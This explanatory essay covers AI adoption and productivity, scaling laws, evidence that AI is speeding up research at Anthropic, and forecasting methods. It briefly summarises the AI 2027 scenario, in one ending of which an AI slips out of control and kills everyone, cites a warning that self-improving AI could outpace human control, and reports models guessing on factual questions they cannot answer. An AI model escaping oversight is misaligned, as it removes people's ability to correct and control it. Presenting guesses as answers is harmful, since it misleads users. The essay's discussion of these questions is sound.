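Electric motors are the standard example of a technology that was slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first American power station in 1882. In 1899, motors still supplied under 5% of the power in American factories, and they didn't supply more than half until around 1920. The big rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

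In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the belts. This saved some energy, as Baily and colleagues explain, but the machines still had to stand where the shaft could reach them.

The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, put them in single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required redesigning the factory and often building a new one, so an owner with a sound steam engine and a solid four-storey mill had good reason to wait.

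Most offices seem to have adopted AI without reorganising their work around it. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees in organisations with AI thought it had made them more productive, while only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate.

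In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the few firms that profit most from AI had fundamentally redesigned the way some work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the story about factories, but it doesn't prove that redesign causes profits, since well-run companies may be better at both. McKinsey also has an interest in this finding because it sells advice on reorganising companies.

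Reorganising work can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year, and the firm takes five of them off production for a year to redesign the work. Output falls to 95 for the same number of hours, so measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five are building something valuable. If output then rises to 110, measured productivity jumps by 16%, although the gain over the old method is 10%. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

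The J-curve is a good reason not to treat today's figures as final, but relying on it is risky because a technology that will never produce gains has the same disappointing figures in its early years. The explanation is more credible if the firms that redesigned their work first are also the first to show gains, and McKinsey's numbers are only weak evidence of that.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

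Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds of invention by how long they raise productivity growth:

- A light bulb makes work easier wherever people install it. Growth rises while it spreads and returns to normal once everyone has one, but output per hour stays higher.
- A dynamo, which generates electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to other inventions, such as the rearranged factory. Each of these gives growth another push.
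- A microscope makes research itself more productive, so it can raise growth for as long as researchers go on finding new uses for it.

By this standard, "permanent" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it covers even an invention like the light bulb, which changes the economy for good but doesn't keep changing it.

A one-time gain in productivity could still be large. The survey figures for May imply that people used generative AI for 6.3% of working hours and saved 2.2% of working hours, or about 21 minutes per hour of use. At that rate, if use eventually reached 40% of working hours, AI would save 14% of all hours and raise output per hour by about 16%. Over fifteen years this would add about one percentage point to annual growth, and then the extra growth would end. The calculation assumes that later uses save as much time as the first ones, which is doubtful, since people presumably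 started with the tasks where AI helped most.

Baily and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. It has spread widely and is still improving, which clearly meets two of the three conditions for a dynamo. There is less evidence for the third, that it leads to further inventions. One promising sign is that 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

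The case for comparing AI to the microscope, as a tool for discovery, has since become much stronger, at least in mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of research problems. A proof is complete once someone has checked it, but a new drug needs years of trials and a new battery needs a factory. AI could therefore speed up discovery a great deal before it speeds up economic growth.

Economists can't yet tell from productivity data which of the three comparisons fits AI. To rule out the light bulb, they would need to see productivity growth stay high after the share of work done with AI stops rising, and that share is still far from its limit.

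### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general argument on delays like these in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people will stay in control of AI and that its effects will arrive over decades, as fast as institutions can adapt. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

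In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and habits. Each stage has its own limits. A better model doesn't automatically become a reliable product, and a hospital that buys such a product still has to work out who is responsible for its mistakes. They expect change to be slower where errors have more serious consequences.

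They also doubted that generative AI was spreading as quickly as people said. Although 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, they relied on an estimate that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The equivalent figure for May 2026 is 6.3%, nearly double the top of that range. If the share keeps doubling about every two years, AI will assist with half of all working hours around 2032. That is later than most enthusiasts expected in 2023, but much sooner than "decades" suggests. Growth could slow well before then.

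In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which rejects both the belief that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this leads to superintelligence. But they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, and they point to a "growing chasm" between its abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

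The data for 2026 fit this view better than they fit the predictions of upheaval by 2024. Capability rose enormously between the two McKinsey surveys, while the share of companies reporting a profit stayed flat. The view will face a harder test if AI gets good at open-ended work. Almost any slow year is consistent with a forecast measured in decades, so testing the view requires specifying what would count against it. A reasonable choice would be a large fall in total employment in a major occupation within a few years, not only among its youngest workers.

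### Whether AI could shorten the delay

An obvious objection is that software is easier to adopt than machinery. A factory owner had to knock down walls to get the full benefit of electric motors, but a company can give every employee a better AI model overnight through computers they already have. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years. New firms don't have to reorganise because they can design their work around AI from the start, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use it more.

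AI might also do the reorganising itself, which electric motors could not. An agent could trace how an order passes through a company, write software to replace the slow steps, test it on last year's orders and draft instructions for the staff. This work normally takes consultants and programmers months. If AI systems become able to do it reliably, the long delay between the arrival of electric power and the redesign of factories is a poor guide to how soon AI will change companies.

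One difficulty with the argument is the cost of running AI agents. Copying an ordinary program costs almost nothing, but an agent uses computing power every time it works. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

Getting permission is a bigger difficulty. An AI agent can draft a plan to merge two departments, but it can't make their managers agree or take legal responsibility if the new system sends a patient the wrong prescription. Many employers don't even have a plan yet. In August 2026, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had already brought in AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for using it.

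The length of the delay depends on how much of it is work and how much is persuasion. AI should reduce the work, and few offices need new buildings, so the whole process is unlikely to take forty years again. Persuasion could become easier too, because managers are easier to persuade when a competitor has halved its costs. But some competitors have to do that first, and the share of companies in McKinsey's survey with large gains from AI has stayed at about 6% for a year.

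## What sets the pace of AI progress

AI models keep improving even when companies are slow to reorganise around them, but the improvement is not guaranteed to stay exponential. Progress has been exponential because developers have multiplied their inputs, such as chips and researchers, year after year. It will remain exponential only if they can keep multiplying those inputs, or if each chip and researcher starts to contribute more.

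### Compute, algorithms and money

The most important input to AI progress is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from spending, which has risen about 3.5-fold a year for the largest training runs. Better chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of 1.4.

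Researchers also keep finding methods that need less compute for the same result. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. This figure is much less certain than the others, because researchers have to infer it from models that differ in many ways at once. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI put the halving time for required compute at anywhere from 5 to 14 months.

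Gains in compute and efficiency multiply. Using five times as much compute three times as efficiently is equivalent to using 15 times as much compute with last year's methods. Researchers call the combined quantity effective compute.

### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that links a model's error to the resources that went into it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next piece of text. As long as they balanced the size of the model against the amount of data, the error followed a simple rule:

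error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

When error scales as compute^(−0.05), using ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the error takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20).

| Compute | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

These returns are very poor, but exponential growth in compute still produces steady progress. With compute growing fivefold a year, the error falls by about 8% every year and halves in under nine years. If compute instead rose fivefold in the first year and then grew by the same absolute amount each year, the error would fall by only 16% over the same period.

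The exact numbers depend on how researchers fit the curve. Some error will always remain, because no model can reliably predict whether a stranger's next sentence will mention Tuesday or Wednesday. Kaplan's formula doesn't account for this irreducible error, but one that a DeepMind team fitted in 2022 does. The team's results imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible error. Halving that error would take roughly 90 times the compute, far less than a million times.

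It is also hard to say how much a given cut in error helps a user. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If the risk falls to 0.5%, it has an even chance of getting through 138. So a steady percentage fall in the per-step risk is enough to make the length of task an agent can complete grow exponentially.

At 8% a year, though, that length would take about nine years to double, while METR's time horizon has recently doubled in under four months. The comparison is loose because an agent's mistakes differ from errors in predicting text, but the gap is so large that training bigger models on more text can't explain most of the recent growth.

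### The dispute over a slowdown

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointment at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

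OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It reportedly used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and the 2020 formula predicts that such an increase cuts error by about a tenth. The modest improvement was therefore roughly in line with the scaling law and is poor evidence that the law had stopped working.

Progress had slowed for a time, however. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and as of July 2026 no later model had stayed on top for even a third as long. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from September 2024, scores 132.7. The gain over those 18 months was 6.5 points, although GPT-4's score could be off by several points.

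By then, companies were turning to reasoning models, which they train largely by reinforcement learning. OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known one, in September 2024. Less than eleven months later, when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the best score had risen by about 17 points.

Many people nonetheless took GPT-5 as proof that progress had stalled. Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". More than 4,000 users signed a petition to get an older model back. Two weeks after the release, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether current AI was about as good as it would be for a while.

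GPT-5 disappointed people partly because they had already seen most of the improvement in earlier models. By 2025 companies were releasing better models every few months, so each step looked small. GPT-5 also wasn't a good test of scaling, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

Newport was largely right about what had happened inside the companies. He compared pretraining to building a car and the later stages of training to souping it up. Bigger pretrained models had stopped being much better, so the companies were tuning the ones they had. He concluded that tuning could improve products incrementally but could not produce the leaps that technology executives were promising.

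In November 2025, Marcus argued in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that AGI is possible but that large language models won't get there, because their unreliability is inherent to the technology. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the demand for computation had "gone completely exponential", Marcus replied that this was growth in costs, which proves nothing about benefits. Kaplan's formula supports him, since an exponential rise in compute produces only a steady percentage cut in error.

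Marcus also described unpublished results from the AI researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah, who compared progress on three benchmarks. Scores on a mathematics test seemed to rise exponentially. Scores on a coding test rose quickly and then flattened, while scores on a test of privacy and understanding other people's minds rose slowly, roughly in a straight line. The coding scores may have flattened only because few unsolved tasks remained, but the slow rise on the third test is harder to explain that way.

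The following year brought evidence against a plateau. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. The host, Rob Wiblin, had recorded a video on why experts had become less convinced that AGI was near, but the mood had changed again by the time he published it. The best time horizon rose about eightfold between January and November 2026, and AI began solving hundreds of research problems in mathematics.

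Newport wrongly assumed that tuning would bring only small gains. Companies had spent little on it compared with pretraining, so they could do much more of it, and it worked extremely well wherever a computer could check the answer. Making models larger also seems to have kept working. Anthropic's Mythos models, reportedly bigger than its Opus models, brought one of the biggest jumps of 2026.

Marcus was wrong that demand was tapering off, since the share of American businesses using AI has risen considerably since then. He has a better case on reliability. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. But a month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm reported a figure of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.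 A model can get a low figure by declining to answer more often, so this result doesn't show that Argon is trustworthy in general, but it does suggest that guessing is less inherent to language models than Marcus thinks.

It is hard to say what ended the lull. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute on each answer. The test on which Epoch AI found no speed-up had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change there could have gone unnoticed.

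### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In 2026 the debate shifted from whether AI progress was slowing to whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. The factor by which AI tools speed up this work is called research acceleration. If that factor is large and keeps growing, progress could continue even after growth in spending slows.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the best evidence, a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

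METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress in a year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

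The result is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR thought a doubling likely but said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

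Judging the pace of progress also depends heavily on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration in AI progress, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On that guess, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help and 1.9 times as fast with it. AI's own contribution would then be a factor of 1.6, somewhat less than the overall 1.9. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

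Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

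Anthropic had played its acceleration down in August, although its preparations to sell shares to the public might seem to have given it a motive to exaggerate. Its public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a factor above 2 as plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

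The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold, though the measurements are too rough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it runs at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors it might meet this test imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

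### From lines of code to research

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, since a longer program is not necessarily a better one.

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise a researcher's output if the code's quality had stayed the same. He used a standard economic model in which output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to a power equal to its share of the researcher's time. If coding used to take half the time, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Output more than doubled in every model he tried, and none of them included AI's help with tasks other than coding.

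If AI researchers got 2.8 times as much done, AI progress would speed up by less than that, because research also needs computers to run experiments on. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, 2.8 times the labour produces algorithmic improvements √2.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Those improvements are only part of the growth in effective compute, so with Epoch AI's growth rates, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.3.

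That is well below METR's 1.9, though within the range that would not have surprised METR. It is also close to what some experts expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Either AI helps Anthropic's researchers with much more than writing code, or the true acceleration is smaller than the study suggests.

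### Google DeepMind's different answer

A month before METR published its study, Google reported no significant acceleration of its research as a whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

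In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Any lab whose programmers use coding agents already meets that definition.

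Kavukcuoglu's remark and his company's report can both be true. Suppose advances now take twice as much work as before because researchers have already used the easy ideas, but AI doubles the amount of work researchers can do. Progress would continue at the old pace, which would have halved without AI. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though progress had not accelerated.

Google may also be behind Anthropic in using AI for research. METR's figure of 1.4 across all developers would fit an industry in which one company has sped up a great deal and others hardly at all. But both companies measure themselves by indexes they designed, and only Anthropic has let an outside team examine its records in this way. An equally thorough study of Google would be more informative than another interview.

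### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra took METR's result at face value and asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. AI is speeding up algorithmic efficiency, not the growth of training compute. For overall progress to double, efficiency must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
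2. Efficiency depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. With no extra compute, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the doubled pace for months takes still more labour, so the figure today may be about ten times.

Cotra compares the factor of ten here to a time warp in which Anthropic's staff live through ten days for every day outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

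She notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Their agreement with her result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programmers in METR's early 2025 trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Her result is also sensitive to the exponent used for labour in the second step. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the factor of 4 to 9 would shrink to between 2.7 and 4.8.

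Cotra then considers what happens if faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still. This compounding would lead to superintelligence within a year, according to what she calls a naive extrapolation.

The conclusion depends heavily on diminishing returns, as a simple example shows. If research now runs at twice its old speed, and its speed doubles again each time it makes the progress that used to take two years, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. If this pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years.

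If each doubling of research speed needs twice as much progress as the one before (two years' worth at the old pace, then four, then eight), every doubling takes a year, and research speeds up exponentially without exploding. If each needs three times as much as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the acceleration gradually fades. Research is running at double speed today in all three cases, so METR's finding doesn't show which one we are in.

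In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight candidates for the trend in AI capability, including a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a definite date. It fitted each candidate to older data and checked how well the fit predicted newer results. On the three measures where progress had sped up, the best candidate overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several curves with continuing acceleration did about as well on individual measures, so the data could not yet settle which trend is right.

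Forecasts differ accordingly. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Kwa's simple model, published in February 2026 and described in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research around 2032. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's study, put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%.

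### AI 2027

The best-known account of compounding research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain uses its best models to do AI research instead of rushing to sell them.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
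|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | A coding assistant | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Nearly as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Better than any human programmer | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Better than any human AI researcher | About 50 times |

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that has superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, the company races against a Chinese rival and its AI eventually kills everyone, and in the other it slows down and keeps control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors never presented 2027 as certain. His median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and had moved to around 2030 by late 2025. Marcus cited that change as evidence that the early date had been hype.

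METR's study renewed discussion of the scenario, and Mowshowitz wrote that real progress was now several months ahead of it. Checking this requires a conversion, because METR measured overall progress and the scenario gives only the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra estimated that a doubled overall pace means algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast. The scenario has algorithmic progress reaching three times its normal speed in January 2027, so Anthropic in October 2026 was between on schedule and about three months early.

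That match covers only the easy part of the scenario. Going from three times to fifty times in eight months requires AI that can choose research directions and judge results, the skills that are hardest for computers to check and for companies to train. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with agents' real work also suggests that reliable autonomy inside the labs is far behind what the scenario assumes.

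CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports a disagreement at a July 2025 workshop over AI's growing role in research. Some observers saw it as the beginning of a rapid acceleration, while others considered it an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers already used.

### What could slow it down

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis supporting this finding, along with other material. Critics of fast timelines have suggested several possible bottlenecks.

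Compute for experiments is probably the most important factor. Researchers with a thousand ideas and enough chips to test ten may gain little from having ten thousand. They could gain a lot from choosing better ones to test, and AI might help with that. Cotra's model instead assumes that labour can always make up for a shortage of computers, so that a hundred times the labour gives ten times the progress.

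Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a company takes ten months to develop a new generation of models, and three of those months go to a final training run that AI can't shorten. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the company could finish at most one generation every three months, a speed-up of about 3.3 times. To reach fifty times, researchers would need to learn most of what they want to know from much smaller and shorter runs.

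Data limits pretraining in particular. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit because a model produces its own data by attempting problems, but it learns less from each hour of computing as the problems get longer. A five-minute task gives the model a result every five minutes, while a week-long task may take even a fast agent many hours. Someone also has to write a good week-long task first, with a reliable way to mark it.

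Electricity and chip supplies limit training compute, and in 2024 they seemed likely to do so before anything else. An Epoch AI study that year concluded that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. At the current growth rate of fivefold a year, developers would reach that size around the end of 2028, so growth would have to slow before the end of the decade.

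Money may run short just as soon. If a training run cost $100 million in early 2023 and the cost rises 3.5-fold a year, it will reach $100 billion in 2028 and $1 trillion in 2030. Revenue has been growing fast enough to support some of this. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. But Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

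Companies or governments could also decide to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", Chan and Huamani report. He warned that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control them.

If spending on training stopped growing, compute would still grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year as chips improved. If algorithms also kept improving at their old rate, effective compute would grow a little over half as fast as it used to. If AI made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, effective compute would instead grow about 14% faster than it used to. But researchers would have to find those improvements with far less growth in the compute available for their experiments. The assumption that they could is the one critics of Cotra's extrapolation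 have most reason to doubt.

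## How to check a claim like this

People could argue for years about whether forecasts like Cotra's extrapolation came true unless there is a resolution criterion, a rule set in advance for deciding. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would complete software tasks of eight hours or more at least half the time, judged by METR or other public evaluations. Anyone can check that forecast because it has a measure, a threshold, a date and a source. It came true about a year early, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

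"AI will change everything permanently by the end of 2024" has a date and nothing else. It also combines several claims that could turn out differently, so it needs several questions:

| Subject | Question | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | On 31 December 2024, can an AI system that the public can use solve at least half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified? | The benchmark's published scores | Yes: at least 55% |
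| Adoption | Do at least a quarter of US businesses use AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2024? | Census Bureau survey | No: about 6% |
| Jobs | Does US unemployment average more than 6% in 2024? | Bureau of Labor Statistics | No: 4.0% |
| Productivity | Does US output per hour grow at an annual rate of at least 3% in the third quarter of 2024? | Bureau of Labor Statistics, first estimate | No: 2.2% |
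| Reversibility | Is business use of AI at least as high in autumn 2025 as a year earlier? | Census Bureau survey, same wording | Yes: about 10%, up from 6% |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The reversibility question has a later date than the others because nobody could tell at the end of 2024 whether a change would last.

### How the threshold decides the verdict

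Every answer in the table depends on its threshold. The answer on adoption would be yes if the threshold were 5% of businesses. It would also be yes if the threshold were a quarter of workers instead of a quarter of businesses, since 31% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs by then.

With a productivity threshold of 2%, the answer would be yes even though growth was no faster than its post-war average. If the jobs question were only whether unemployment rose, the answer would also be yes, because the rate rose from 3.6% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, though few people would blame AI for the increase.

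With a capability threshold of 70%, the answer would depend on whether a model counts when it is announced or when it is released, because OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score of 71.7% but didn't release it until April 2025. If "permanently" means for ten years rather than one, nobody can check before 2034 whether the change was permanent.

An enthusiast could therefore answer yes on all five subjects, and a sceptic could answer no on four and "too early to tell" on the fifth, without either misreporting a figure. They can avoid this by agreeing on a threshold before the results are in, and choosing one that the measure is unlikely to reach unless the claim is true. Unemployment of 6% isn't an ideal threshold, because an ordinary recession could cause it.

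People who disagree can use a bet to set a threshold. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one person expected US unemployment of about 4% in 2027 and another expected more than 6%. The first proposed betting on whether the year's average would exceed 8%, according to FRED, a public database of economic statistics.

### Scoring two forecasters

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic had answered the five questions in advance:

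| Question | Answer | Enthusiast | Squared gap | Sceptic | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Adoption | No | 70% | 0.49 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Jobs | No | 40% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Productivity | No | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Reversibility | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.18 | | 0.13 |

The sceptic scores better despite being badly wrong about capability, which is probably the result people would remember. Both do better than someone answering 50% every time, who would score 0.25. Guessing at random between 0% and 100% would average about 0.33.

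Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when q equals p. So a forecaster does best by giving their honest probability.

Five questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. If productivity had grown by 3.1% that quarter instead of 2.2%, the sceptic's score would have been 0.29 and the enthusiast would have won easily. Quarterly productivity figures often change by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI. Even after a hundred questions, the margin of error on how often events happen is about ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell a forecaster whose predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose predictions come true 60% of the time.

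A single spectacular success is even weaker evidence. If 500 people each predict a different surprise that has a 1% chance of happening, about five will be right, and those five will get the most attention.

### The record of organised forecasts

Contests and surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose the questions and record every answer. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group offered prizes to forecasters on the website Hypermind for predicting scores on four benchmarks. The best known were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level.

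When the forecasts were made, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, almost reaching the 2025 forecast three years early. The result was published on 30 June, the day the first forecast fell due. If it had been published a day later, the record on the due date would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

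Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that MATH reached 69.6% and MMLU 86.4%, both well within the range he had predicted. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again too low on MMLU; their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. AI had done better than either group expected:

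| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the mathematics Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, there was no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, even though this example looks like a clear win for the experts. Both groups were much too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

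Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change, and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. People who were more accurate about the near future did not hold noticeably different views on the risks up to 2100, so the tournament is little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

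### What AI researchers expected

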